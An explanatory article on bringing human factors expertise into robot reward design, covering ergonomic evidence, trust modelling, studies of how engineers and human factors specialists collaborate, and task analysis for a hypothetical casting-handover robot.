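# Using Human Factors Expertise in Robot Learning and Reward Design for Safety-Critical Work

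## What human factors specialists know and how robots learn from rewards

Human factors, or ergonomics, is the study of how people interact with the equipment, tasks and surroundings of their work, and the practice of designing those things to suit people. Robot learning is the part of robotics in which a machine acquires its behaviour from data or from trial and error, instead of following movements a programmer specified in advance. Both fields apply wherever a learning robot works close to people, such as on an assembly line, in a vehicle, in a hospital or at the scene of an emergency.

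The behaviour of a robot that learns from rewards often depends on its reward function, the formula that scores its actions and that the learning algorithm is designed to maximise. If the formula omits something about the people nearby, the algorithm isn't directly rewarded for learning it. Human factors specialists have much of the missing knowledge, but it is in the form of injury statistics, attention experiments and design guidelines, while an algorithm needs numbers it can compute at every moment of a task.

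### The three branches of human factors

The most widely used definition of human factors and ergonomics comes from the International Ergonomics Association (IEA), the federation of the field's professional societies. It appears in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Other Definitions of HF E*. The definition covers both the science of how people interact with the other parts of a system and the profession that applies this science to design. The profession aims to improve both human well-being and the performance of the whole system. A specialist who redesigns a workstation is therefore responsible for its output and for protecting the backs of the people who stand at it.

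Human factors has physical, cognitive and organisational branches, described at length in *Principles and guidelines for human factors/ergonomics (HFE) design and management* (2021), by the International Labour Organization (ILO, the United Nations agency for work) and the IEA. The physical branch deals with how force, repetition, awkward posture and vibration at work strain the muscles, joints, heart and lungs. Coenen, Kingma and colleagues (2012) report a typical finding in *Cumulative Low Back Load at Work as a Risk Factor*. They measured the forces at workers' hands in Dutch companies, coded postures from video, and calculated the turning force at the base of the spine. They squared this force, because heavy loads raise the risk of injury more than frequent ones do, and added it up over a working week. They then followed the workers for three years. Among the 1,086 people with complete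 data, the fifth with the highest cumulative load had about twice the odds of back pain as the lowest fifth, after adjustment for age, job stress and other influences.

In the raw counts, 62 per cent of the most loaded group reported back pain against 50 per cent of the least loaded, a smaller difference than "twice the odds" suggests. Many participants had back pain before the study began, and the middle groups showed no clear rise. The harm seems to be concentrated at the top of the range, which makes it hard for an engineer to justify subtracting a fixed penalty for every kilogram lifted.

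Cognitive human factors covers perception, memory, reasoning and decision making. Its best-known result is the vigilance decrement: people become worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces this result to laboratory studies that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, in which performance dropped after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) describes the decrement as one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology.

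It does not appear everywhere, though. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 experts as they read the mammograms of about 1.07 million women in ordinary clinical practice. Over as many as 200 cases without a 20-minute break, the experts' detection of cancer did not fall, and the share of women they sent for further tests dropped from 4.66 per cent at the start to 3.24 per cent by the 200th case. The experts set their own pace and chose their own breaks, which Mackworth's observers could not do. A person who supervises a robot working at a fixed rate is probably closer to Mackworth's observers. The two settings also differed in the experience of the people and the stakes of the job, so the comparison cannot prove that pace explains the different results.

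Organisational human factors covers the arrangements around the task, such as teamwork, communication and the design of working times (*What is Ergonomics?*, an online primer that reproduces the IEA's definitions). The evidence in this branch tends to be thinner. In *An Evidence-Based Multidisciplinary Practice Guideline to Reduce the Workload due to Lifting*, Kuijer, Verbeek and colleagues (2014) found moderate evidence that well-staffed, specially trained lifting teams spare their colleagues from lifting patients without having more back complaints themselves. Their conclusion that a ban on manual lifting helps only where workers have a practical alternative rests on expert consensus.

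The same guideline states much more firmly that training people in lifting technique does not prevent back pain. Such training might in theory cut the load on the back by 5 to 10 per cent, but Kuijer and colleagues thought workers were unlikely to achieve and sustain that reduction. Changing the working height does reduce the load. Human factors specialists generally prefer to change the work before they instruct the worker. When designers think about the worker last, the result is what ILO and IEA call "leftover design", in which the technology takes the tasks it can do and people get whatever remains, whether or not it suits them.

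### States, actions and rewards

Engineers usually describe a robot's task as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state, which includes everything relevant to the task. The robot takes an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the reward function returns a number. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) use a version for teams, in which the next state and the reward also depend on the person's action.

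The algorithm does not look for the action with the highest immediate reward. It looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Each r is the reward at one step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The choice of γ determines how far ahead the robot takes consequences into account. If each step lasts a minute and γ is 0.99, a reward or penalty one hour away counts at 55 per cent of its full value, and one at the end of an eight-hour shift counts at 0.8 per cent. Back pain that appears after three months would have almost no effect on what such a robot learns, even if the reward included a penalty for it.

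The description so far assumes that the robot can see the whole state, but it usually cannot when people are involved, because their beliefs and intentions are hidden. Engineers then use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The robot assigns a probability to each possible value of the hidden quantity and updates these probabilities, which together are called its belief, as evidence arrives.

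Chen and colleagues built one around trust. In their task, a robot arm and a person clear a table of three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. As the robot reaches for an object, the person either lets it continue or steps in and takes the object. The team earns 3 points if the robot clears the glass, loses 9 if the robot drops it, and gets 0 if the person steps in. Someone who wants a good score should therefore let the robot take the glass only if the robot's chance of success seems better than three in four. For the can, which earns 2 points or loses 4, the threshold is two in three. Dropping a bottle loses no points, so the person never has a reason to take one from the robot.

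The robot cannot see how reliable the person thinks it is, but it can infer this trust from what the person does. In an invented example, the robot starts by assuming that its partner's trust is equally likely to be low or high. A low-trust partner would take over the glass 80 per cent of the time, and a high-trust partner 10 per cent. If the partner does take over, the probability of low trust rises from 50 to 89 per cent (0.8 divided by 0.8 + 0.1). If the robot had reached for a bottle and the partner had not intervened, it would have learned very little, because nearly all partners let the robot move a bottle. The robot's policy chooses actions based on both the visible state and its belief about trust. The model treats trust as part of the state and does not reward the robot for being trusted, which would raise different problems.

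### Three ways to obtain a policy

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to favour the actions that earned high rewards. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* that most such methods maximise reward with no separate safety limits. A robot that learns without a model of the world also cannot learn to avoid a destructive action until it has tried that action or a similar one. Developers therefore do much of the training in simulation, where the people are simulated too. Gu and colleagues describe a packaging robot that learned to act ahead of its human partner under a highly engineered reward. Its developers did not test the trained policy in the real world, or with people other than those in the training data.

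A robot can learn by imitating demonstrations, without a reward function. A person performs the task, often by guiding the robot's arm or operating it remotely, and the algorithm learns to predict which action the person took in each state. The simplest form is called behavioural cloning. It is quick and avoids dangerous experiments, but the robot also copies its teacher's bad habits and has little guidance in situations the teacher never showed it. Completing the task is also a weak test of what the robot has learned. In *Humanoid Factors*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) argue that this usual measure in robotics overlooks human factors principles that matter to the people nearby. They assessed a humanoid robot's control algorithm against one such principle, Fitts's law, which states that people take longer to reach targets that are small or far away.

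Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. If a nurse always carries a full cup upright and takes the longer way round a bed, the algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain those choices, perhaps one with penalties for tilting the cup and passing close to a patient. The robot can then use that reward to choose actions in a room where nobody has demonstrated the task, where a cloned policy may fail. However, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every choice then scores the same. Engineers reduce the number of candidates by making assumptions about which features of the situation could matter and how people choose.

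### The noisy-choice model

The usual assumption about how people choose is that they mostly pick the better option and sometimes do not, with mistakes becoming rarer as they become more costly:

P(choice) ∝ exp(k × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing the expression by its sum over all the options gives a probability. The number k measures how consistently the person follows the reward. At k = 0 the choice is random, and when k is large the person almost always takes the best option.

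Suppose a worker can receive a part at waist height, which is worth 1 to the worker, or above the shoulder, which is worth 0. With a low k of 0.5, the probability of choosing waist height is exp(0.5) / (exp(0.5) + exp(0)), or 62 per cent. With a high k of 5, the probability is 99.3 per cent.

The same arithmetic governs what the robot concludes from a single observation. Suppose the robot is weighing whether the worker prefers waist height by one unit or the high position by one unit, and the worker then takes one part above the shoulder. If the engineer has set k to 5, that observation favours the second hypothesis by 148 to 1. If k is 0.5, the ratio is only 1.6 to 1. If the engineer sets k too high, the robot treats a slip or a moment's hurry as a firm preference.

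The data cannot determine k and the rewards separately, because doubling every reward and halving k predicts exactly the same choices. The model also assumes that errors vary randomly around what the person wants. A worker who reaches high every time because a guard rail blocks the lower position is not making random errors. The learned rewards will wrongly favor high reaches unless the engineer knows about the rail, which is the kind of constraint human factors specialists routinely identify.

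### Trust, mental workload and situation awareness

Trust is a person's attitude that the robot will help them reach a goal in an uncertain situation. It differs from reliance, which is what the person does. In the table-clearing task, someone with little trust would still let the robot carry a bottle, because nothing is at stake. Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a robot and how well the robot performs. Chen and colleagues saw poor calibration when inexperienced participants stopped the robot from moving the wine glass, even though it could handle every object on the table. The opposite error, too much trust, leaves people unready to step in when the robot fails.

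To measure trust, Chen and colleagues used four questions from the researcher Bonnie Muir. After each object, participants rated from 1 to 7 how predictable the robot's behaviour was from moment to moment, how far they could count on it to do its job, how much faith they had that it would cope with similar situations in future, and how much they trusted it overall. The trust score was the average of the four ratings. An average suits a model with one hidden number, but it can give a predictable but unreliable robot the same score as a reliable one that is hard to predict.

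Mental workload is how much of a person's limited attention and thinking capacity a task takes up. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), from the 1980s. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also compare the six items in pairs to show which mattered most, and these comparisons are used to weight the average. Many researchers skip this step. A lower score is not always better. Watching a machine that rarely fails may take little effort, but Mackworth found that people miss signals during long, uneventful watches.

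Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A worker beside a robot arm might see that it has stopped, understand that it is waiting for a part, and expect it to swing left when the part arrives. Researchers usually measure situation awareness with probes. They freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask where the arm is, what it is holding and where it will go next, then score the answers against the facts. Researchers can't freeze a working production line, so they may ask the questions while work continues and record the speed and accuracy of the answers.

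All three measures depend on interrupting people or asking them afterwards. A robot that has to respond to a worker's trust or workload from second to second needs a proxy measure, something it can observe and use to estimate them, such as how often the worker intervenes.

### An example: handing over castings

At a hypothetical workstation, a robot arm hands an assembly worker 60 metal castings an hour, each weighing 4 kg. The worker stands, takes each casting with both hands and sets it in a fixture straight ahead, 100 cm above the floor. Over eight hours, the worker handles 480 castings, or 1,920 kg in total. The engineer's first reward function gives 1 point for each casting delivered and nothing for anything else.

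The lifting equation of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) illustrates what is missing. The equation, described in *Applications Manual for the Revised NIOSH Lifting Equation* (Waters, Putz-Anderson and Garg, 1994), starts from 23 kg, the limit under ideal conditions, and multiplies it by six factors of 1 or less. These account for how far the load is from the body, its height, how far it travels up or down, how far it lies to one side, how often the worker lifts and how good the grip is. At one lift a minute for most of a shift, the frequency factor alone is 0.75.

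| Where the robot offers the casting | Recommended limit | Casting's weight as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the ankles, 100 cm high, straight ahead | 13.3 kg | 0.3 |
| 60 cm from the ankles, 150 cm high, 90 degrees to one side | 3.6 kg | 1.1 |

The manual's design goal is a share of 1.0 or less, so the same casting is well within the limit in the first position and over it in the second. (Both rows assume a fair grip. The equation does not apply to one-handed or seated lifting, and nobody knows how steeply the risk of injury rises with the share.) The reward function gives one point per casting in either position. If the second position shortens the arm's path, it earns slightly more, because discounting makes an earlier delivery worth more.

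The reward function leaves out much more than the worker's back. The robot earns its point whether or not the worker was looking when the gripper opened, and whether the worker had a firm hold or fumbled the casting a moment later. The score includes no incentive to wait while the worker clears a jammed fixture. The algorithm cannot distinguish a worker who has stopped trusting the arm and hangs back from one who trusts it too much and reaches in before it has stopped. Kuijer and colleagues' evidence suggests that a course in safe lifting is unlikely to make up for a badly placed handover. The engineer would have to change where the arm stops, and this reward function gives the algorithm no incentive to change it.

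## Why engineers and human factors specialists work apart, and how to bring them together

A human factors specialist would soon notice that the casting robot's second handover position is bad. Many robot teams have no such specialist, and do little themselves to learn about users. Aschenbrenner, van Tol and colleagues (2021), in *An explorative study on how human-robot interaction is taken into account*, questioned eleven teams of robot developers, with 68 members in total. Nineteen members were software engineers, and one was a user experience designer, whose job is to make a product easy and pleasant to use. Ten of the eleven teams had run no quantitative user study. Only three had spoken to anyone from the group they considered their most important users, and one of those three had named its own team as that group.

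Five teams knew there would be bystanders near their robot but did not take them into account, four did, and two expected no bystanders. Aschenbrenner and colleagues also asked what each team's main users were responsible for. A company whose robot performs medical procedures, with no other person present, replied that patients had "to not disturb the robot during operation". Another team hoped to reduce a factory worker's workload, but said the worker was responsible for being quick enough not to hold up the line. If an engineer wrote a reward from that description, the robot would be rewarded for the speed of the line and the worker would have to keep up.

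Only four of the eleven teams were companies, and no company agreed to a follow-up interview. The other seven were student teams at Delft University of Technology, each building a robot for a paying client. More experienced engineers might give users more attention. But some developers declined to take part because they thought their robot was too autonomous for the questions to apply, so the teams that replied may have been unusually interested in people. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how common the problem is across the industry. Still, basic training in human factors methods was evidently not enough to make the student teams use them, since at least six of the seven ran no quantitative user study.

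### An old complaint

In *Critical Considerations for Human-Robot Interface Development* (2002), Adams complained that robotics researchers built most of a robot before they thought about the interface people would use to control it, and that many then called the interface "intuitive" without testing it on users. Adams, a computer scientist, did not accept that users were too hard to reach, since human factors researchers had managed to study pilots, astronauts, soldiers and air traffic controllers. She also admitted that one of her own earlier experiments, which used students, could not predict how soldiers or rescue workers would manage.

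A visit to the workplace can reveal things an engineer could easily miss from a desk. In one of Adams's examples, the operators of Kodak's film-coating machines wore earplugs against the noise, so an audible alarm would have been useless to them.

Fourteen years later, in 2016, Thomas Sheridan, who had developed a widely used account of how people supervise robots, reviewed the state of human-robot interaction. Aschenbrenner and colleagues cite his review to show that a gap still separated human factors professionals from robotics engineers. In their own interviews, they found something very close to the 2002 complaint. All seven student teams wanted their robot to be intuitive and thought its users would need no special skills. When pressed, every team described something that users would have to learn.

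The vehicle industry still emphasizes technology. Hentati and Moldovan (2026) write in *Integrating Human-Centred Design Approach Into the Safety Assurance of CCAM Systems* that the development of connected and automated vehicles has focused on technical safety, which does not by itself lead people to adopt the vehicles.

Since 2002, human factors knowledge has come to matter beyond the interface. Adams was writing mainly about people who command or monitor robots through screens and controls. A learning robot that shares a workspace with people also affects them through the way it moves. Its reward function shapes that movement, so a specialist who advises only on the interface cannot influence it.

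### Specialists in car companies

The most detailed evidence about working practices comes from researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg. For *Human factors in developing automated vehicles*, Pir Muhammad, Knauss and Bärgman (2023) interviewed ten people from five Swedish automotive companies: five human factors specialists, four engineers and one person who was both. They also interviewed two leading academics. They took notes instead of recording because they expected people to discuss sensitive shortcomings in their companies. *Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development*, by Pir Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues (2023), uses the same ten industry interviews to describe everyday practice, so the two papers are one body of evidence.

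Most interviewees said their companies used human factors expertise mainly for displays, warnings and controls. They described little or no direct contact between human factors specialists and the engineers who develop automated driving. One specialist could reach those engineers only through their group leader, and another spent a lot of time walking around the company to find people. Only a few interviewees mentioned experiments with human participants, and these covered only new functions. Typically, a researcher rode along with a test driver.

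Yet much of what passengers and other road users experience depends on engineering outside the displays. Pir Muhammad and colleagues give the example of path planning, the software that chooses where and how fast the vehicle goes. Many people see this as pure engineering, but it determines whether passengers are comfortable and whether other drivers can predict what the vehicle will do. If these companies trained a driving policy from a reward, the engineers writing the reward would seldom meet the people who study passengers.

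Two later studies looked for remedies. For *Requirements Strategy for Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development*, Pir Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 professionals from 12 automotive companies around the world. They approached 39 people and chose only those with some knowledge of human factors, so the interviews left out engineers who had never worked with the subject. Pir Muhammad's doctoral thesis, *Bridging Worlds* (2025), includes these interviews and adds a survey about where in a company human factors specialists should work.

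### Testing the explanations

**Late involvement.** Car companies used to settle their requirements, the written statements of what a product must do, before development began, with input from human factors specialists. Many have since moved towards agile development, in which small teams work in cycles of a few weeks, make their own decisions and revise the plan as they go. With less planning at the start, specialists can easily arrive too late. One complained to Pir Muhammad and colleagues that engineers thought of human factors as "putting nice wallpaper on the wall". But the specialists did not want the old system back. Several said handing over a document and waiting had not worked, and that they needed to be present while the teams made their decisions. Their accounts support continuous involvement more than early involvement.

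**Human factors requirements can be written in prose when engineers need numbers.** One specialist gave Pir Muhammad and colleagues the example that a vehicle should never surprise other road users, and admitted that the company was not yet good at managing such requirements. A reward function needs a quantity, so an engineer might subtract points whenever the driver behind brakes harder than a certain threshold. This proxy would miss a driver who was startled but did not brake, and it would penalise the vehicle for braking that somebody else caused. Someone would also have to find the right threshold. Pir Muhammad gives a hypothetical requirement that a vehicle keep "X meters" away from vehicles longer than four metres so that the driver feels safe, but the engineer needs a value for X.

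This explanation fits cognitive human factors better than physical human factors, where the NIOSH lifting equation already provides numbers. Engineers also don't always want a number. "Put questions on teams, not requirements", one of them told Pir Muhammad and colleagues, who explain that detailed, fixed requirements interfere with a team's freedom to find its own solution. When the researchers later presented their findings at a workshop of 28 people from industry and research, as many participants disagreed with this advice as agreed with it, and 40 per cent were neutral.

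Engineers and human factors specialists work to different standards of proof. Software engineers can write a test once, give it a fixed pass mark and run it automatically after every change. A fixed procedure and pass mark are hard to define for tests that involve people, because people adapt to a machine and differ from one another. A specialist in the Swedish interviews conceded that human factors tests lack the formality of software tests. An engineer who worked on safety worried that tests and simulations of any kind cannot easily show that a safety case is complete, and thought it might be better to argue from requirements.

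Specialists also use inexpensive evaluations with a handful of participants, which are good at finding problems but cannot show that none remain. A specialist may therefore be satisfied with a study that an engineer thinks proves nothing. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on remarks by two or three people.

**Vocabulary.** The people Pir Muhammad and colleagues interviewed defined human factors very differently, and the specialists also disagreed among themselves. Some emphasised safety, others displays or what users prefer. One engineer was not sure what "human factors requirements" meant. Separate journals and conferences probably make this confusion worse, but the interviews offer much weaker evidence for that than for the confusion itself.

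Short release cycles are one explanation for why engineers and human factors specialists work apart. Agile development was not the main topic planned for the Swedish interviews, but the interviewees kept bringing it up, which makes this explanation more credible than if an interviewer had suggested it. If a study needs 24 workers and the team can test three a day, the sessions alone take eight of the ten working days in a two-week cycle, leaving two days to recruit the workers and analyse the results. By then the software may have changed. A learned policy makes this harder because retraining can alter the robot's behaviour in ways that nobody intended, and the team then has to decide whether the earlier results still apply.

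Software companies have their own way of testing quickly, called continuous experimentation, in which they release variations of a product to real users and compare the data. Pir Muhammad interviewed eight professionals about using this method for human factors and concluded that it was not enough. Human factors studies often need participants with particular abilities or limitations, personal data that privacy law protects, special equipment and longer observation.

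But a shortage of time cannot be the whole explanation. One specialist told Pir Muhammad and colleagues about people who spent three person-years on things they never tested with real humans, then said there had been no time. Adams had already suggested in 2002 that a team unable to test every release with users could test the first prototype, one or two later prototypes, and then two or three versions of the finished system.

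The Delft students told Aschenbrenner and colleagues that not every client cared about the robot's users, and that the engineers did not think about good usability unless the client asked for it. Some teams treated the client as the user, although the client would never operate the robot. A similar problem occurs between companies. An engineer in the Swedish interviews explained that suppliers often have no access to drivers and rely on the car manufacturer to tell them what drivers need. If the manufacturer leaves something out, the supplier may never find out that it matters.

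A shortage of specialists can also keep the two groups apart. One Swedish company tried to put an interface expert in every team but did not have enough experts to continue. The evidence for this is firmer than for most of the other explanations because it comes from something a company tried, while the others rely largely on what people believe. No study has compared companies that removed one of these obstacles with companies that left it in place, so nobody knows which matters most.

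### The engineers' side

Some engineers want more help than they get. An engineering manager told Pir Muhammad and colleagues that the developers had always wanted the human factors requirements, but the designers did not take part in the teams' planning sessions. In the Swedish workshop, all the engineers highly rated the proposals for bringing human factors knowledge to their teams. After completing their questionnaire, ten of the eleven robot teams said they would like to know more about their users.

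Advice from human factors specialists can be too general. One specialist described a "requirement bible" for driver interfaces, a long list drawn from research and common knowledge, but added that much depends on the context, so the requirements may not all apply. An engineer given the list still has to work out which entries matter for their vehicle.

Emergency braking illustrates the difficulty. Human factors research shows that drivers dislike a car that intervenes when they see no need, so the system should wait, but it also has to brake early enough to avoid the crash. Pir Muhammad and colleagues note that designers can look for a balance using drivers' comfort zones, the margins within which drivers feel at ease. An engineer cannot work out from the advice to "avoid nuisance interventions" how many tenths of a second the system should wait. That figure depends on the speed, the road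 and the driver, and somebody has to measure it.

Specialists sometimes cannot supply precise requirements at the start. A human factors expert in the international interviews pointed out that in autonomous driving, nobody knows at first what the sensors will detect or what the system can do, so it is too early to break a broad goal into detailed requirements. The same expert said developers regard documentation as extra work. These are reasonable objections to long documents, but they do not explain why a team would avoid watching a few people use the product.

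### A disagreement about the specialist's job

Human factors specialists disagree about their role as software that learns from data takes over more of the driving. Pir Muhammad and colleagues concluded that specialists are too few to run every study, so they should advise the teams, supply checklists and teach engineers to run experiments themselves. In the workshop, 72 per cent of respondents agreed that developers must run human factors experiments. However, two human factors experts gave very low ratings to the proposed changes to their profession's role.

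A human factors specialist who coaches ten teams can influence more decisions than one who spends months on a single experiment. But designing a sound experiment with people takes skill, and an engineer without it might test a robot on three colleagues from the same office and conclude that it suits everyone. This could be worse than knowing that no one has tested it.

The relationship between human factors and user experience design also causes friction. One respondent to Pir Muhammad's survey complained that when people hear "human factors" they now think of a designer, and that most companies see no value in someone trained in cognitive ergonomics. Another wanted human factors and safety to have a place in senior management. These respondents see their profession as shaping what the machine does. If companies think of it as a branch of interface design, they will not invite specialists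 to discuss a reward function.

Pir Muhammad and colleagues think the technology encourages this. In their experience, people in the industry increasingly regard automated driving as separate from humans, and companies turn to data instead. Driving data can show that people braked but may not show why, and finding out why is a large part of what a human factors specialist can offer a team that trains policies.

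### Where the specialists should sit

Most Swedish interviewees who discussed the matter wanted specialists inside the development teams. Since there are too few specialists for this, Pir Muhammad asked where a limited number would do the most good. A workshop of about 30 people produced eleven options. Pir Muhammad removed "one expert in each team" as unrealistic and sent the other ten to 92 people, mainly specialists and developers in the automated vehicle industry. Thirty-one replied, most with a background in human factors. The table gives their opinions of six options and the main drawback workshop participants saw in each.

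| Where the specialist sits | Effect on the product | Ease of arranging it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| User experience team | Highest | Highest | The work may shrink to user experience |
| Team that defines the product's features | High | Middling | Requirements may disappear as others work out the details |
| With whoever is responsible for the whole system | High | Lowest | Too far from the developers |
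| Safety team | Fairly high | High | Attention may go only to safety |
| Separate human factors team | Middling | High | Poor communication with other teams |
| Team that writes detailed software requirements | Low | Low | Problems that appear later may go unnoticed |

The differences among the top few options are uncertain because the statistical ranges around their scores overlap. The scores also reflect respondents' opinions, and nobody measured whether any of these arrangements led to a better vehicle.

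The user experience team comes first on both counts, but it seems a poor choice for a learning robot. A specialist there would probably work on displays, where the Swedish companies already concentrated their expertise. The team that defines the features is more promising, because it decides what the robot is for and what counts as doing the job well, which is what a reward function is supposed to express.

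A specialist who attended only those meetings would still miss a lot. At the same workshop, Pir Muhammad asked at what level of detail human factors requirements belong. Twelve of 16 people chose the broadest level, the product's features, and nobody chose "every level". The presenters then showed examples from a lane-keeping system. One was a requirement to process camera images in under 100 milliseconds, so that late information would not confuse the driver. When they asked again, 12 of 20 people chose "every level". The presenters had chosen the examples, so some of this change may be persuasion. Still, the camera example is a fair one, and the casting robot has an equivalent. A small software setting controls how long the gripper holds on after the worker starts to pull, and it affects whether the worker drops the casting.

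A robot company with two or three human factors specialists could keep them in one small group, where they can share methods, and also assign each of them to the teams whose software controls how the robot moves near people. One interviewee told Pir Muhammad and colleagues about a similar arrangement, in which human factors staff sometimes worked as a separate team and sometimes wrote requirements with engineers. Several survey respondents would object to any separate group, because they believed specialists achieve most when they work alongside the people solving the problem. If the specialists regularly attended the engineers' planning sessions, that would answer part of the objection and address the engineering manager's complaint about absent designers.

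### Who approves the reward

The people in these studies were developing vehicles in general, and nobody asked them who should approve a learned robot's reward. The nearest evidence is about who owns human factors requirements. Pir Muhammad and colleagues studied this question using what they call a requirements strategy, which is a company's plan for who owns its requirements, how it writes and stores them, and when it reviews them. Pir Muhammad had earlier developed the idea with colleagues at a telecommunications company, a maker of security alarms and an automotive supplier, modeling it on companies' existing software testing strategies.

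The researchers turned the strategy into eight propositions and classed each interviewee as supporting, neutral or opposed on each one. Nobody opposed the idea that clear ownership helps. One company had hired a product owner (the person who decides what a team works on next) who spent half her time on user experience design. Her team now wrote the human factors requirements itself. Interviewees agreed less on whether such key people should hold the expertise. Two rejected the idea, and one of them thought everybody could have an opinion on human factors.

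A sensible arrangement would make the robot's product owner responsible for the whole reward and require a human factors specialist to approve every part that affects people. Different people should hold the two roles, because a product owner who is accountable for the number of castings delivered has a reason to accept a pace that wears the worker out. The specialist would review the reward before training, then check the robot's actual behaviour before release, because a policy can earn a high score in ways its designers did not foresee.

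A team that retrains its policy every day and has to wait for the specialist's signature each time will soon look for ways around the specialist. The team could require approval only for changes to what the worker can feel or see, such as where the arm stops, how fast it approaches and when the gripper opens. Changes to how the arm picks castings out of a bin would not need a signature unless they altered the handover.

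### What passes between them

The simplest thing a specialist can give an engineer is a checklist. One academic whom Pir Muhammad and colleagues interviewed suggested listing common human limitations, such as fatigue, distraction and excessive workload. A checklist can reach many teams at little cost, but it doesn't include the numbers for a particular workplace. The interviewees also offered no evidence that checklists had improved a product.

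Engineers can give specialists a prototype in return. One specialist liked to ask engineers for a "Wizard of Oz" car, in which a hidden person does what the automation will eventually do. Passengers react as if the car were driving itself, so the team learns what passengers need before writing the software. The casting team could similarly have an operator steer the arm remotely to several handover positions while workers take the castings. This would ease some of the time pressure of the release cycle, because the study can begin before there is a policy to train. The team would still have to test the trained policy, which may move the arm differently than the operator did.

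Finally, both sides need a record of why the reward was designed as it was. Pir Muhammad and colleagues warn that agile teams may keep the finished software and discard the studies behind it, so a later team may repeat the work or unknowingly undo a good decision. They recommend linking each design decision to the human factors knowledge that supports it, and everyone who rated this recommendation at their workshop agreed with it. In the international interviews, however, two human factors experts saw little use for such links in development, and one of the two thought the links were useful mainly for reporting.

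The record is more likely to be useful if it is short and helps the team decide when to test again. For the casting robot, the team could record that the arm should stop close to the worker, straight ahead and about 100 cm above the floor. The entry would include the lifting equation as the reason, the names of the product owner and the specialist who agreed to it, and the assumptions: a 4 kg casting, 60 lifts an hour, a standing worker and a two-handed grip. The team would look at the entry in its regular reviews, a practice that seven of the interviewees in the international study supported and none opposed. If the factory then decided to let workers sit down, the engineer would see that the lifting equation no longer applied and that the handover position needed a new study.

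## Studying the work before writing the reward

The casting team's record depends on assumptions about the load, the pace and how the worker stands and grips. An engineer who copied these from the factory's written procedure could still get some wrong. A human factors specialist checks them by studying the work. *Implementation and Evaluation of multimodal input/output channels for task-based industrial robot programming* (2015) recommends such a study for every task, using observation, interviews and shadowing (following workers through their day), because workers are more likely to accept a system that fits their needs. For a robot that hands people heavy objects, safety is a better reason to do the study.

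The specialist first decides whom to study. At the casting workstation, at least four groups of people matter:

- The operator takes the castings and spends the whole shift within reach of the arm.
- Bystanders bring parts, walk past or stop to talk, usually without any training on the robot.
- The maintainer goes where nobody else does, often when something has already gone wrong.
- The supervisor sets the pace, decides who works at the station and answers for its output.

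The workstation is hypothetical, and so is everything the specialist finds there in this section.

### Breaking the task down

Hierarchical task analysis divides the overall goal of a job into smaller goals, with a plan that states their order and the conditions for each. Because it describes goals instead of movements, a team can use it to compare ways of sharing the work between a person and a robot. *Using role-play and Hierarchical Task Analysis for designing human-robot interaction* (2025) cites applications to medication errors, factory production cells and human-robot work on a space station.

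At the casting station, the overall goal is to fit castings into the fixture. The specialist divides it into five:

1. Check that the fixture is empty.
2. Take the casting from the gripper: grasp it with both hands, take its weight, and pull it clear when the gripper opens.
3. Seat the casting in the fixture.
4. Check that the clamp has closed.
5. Clear a jam.

The plan is to do 1 to 4 in order, once a minute. If the clamp does not close, the operator does 5 and goes back to 3.

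An analyst could keep dividing goals indefinitely, so a common rule is to stop when failure is unlikely and its consequences would be minor. Suppose operators drop one casting in a thousand. At 480 castings a shift, that is about one drop every two shifts, and a 4 kg casting can break a foot. The specialist therefore splits the second goal into three parts but leaves the first undivided, since it takes a glance.

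The plan already shows a gap in the engineer's description of the robot's cycle, which is to pick up a casting, carry it, present it, release it and return. The description has no branch for a jam, so the arm keeps bringing castings to an operator who has gone back a step. The hierarchy also leaves out the maintenance technician, because fitting castings is not the technician's goal. Repairing the cell needs a separate analysis.

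### Watching the work as people do it

Specialists distinguish work as imagined, which is what managers, designers and procedures assume people do, from work as done. Welfare, Hallowell and colleagues (2019), in *Consider the Human Work Experience when Integrating Robotics in the Workplace*, found a large difference between the two at an American assembly plant. They interviewed 50 assembly workers and found that delivering raw materials by hand was the job people most wanted, because it let them move around, talk to colleagues, vary their tasks and make their own decisions. Managers had described the same job as the plant's biggest problem, because delays held up production, and it seemed an obvious one to give to a robot. The workers did want robots to carry large pallets of sheet metal, which is dangerous.

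The employer chose the participants, and the study covered one plant, so other workers may want different things. Still, a robotics team that relied on the managers would have automated the wrong deliveries. Welfare and colleagues later refocused their research on how robots can improve workers' health and safety.

At the casting station, the written procedure requires an operator who finds a jam to press stop, wait for the arm to return to its resting position, clear the fixture and restart the cell, which takes two minutes. The specialist sees operators lean in and free the casting by hand in ten seconds, while the arm holds the next one beside them. With six jams a shift, anyone who followed the procedure would finish 12 castings short. A faster restart would remove most of the pressure to skip the procedure, while telling operators to obey it would leave that pressure in place.

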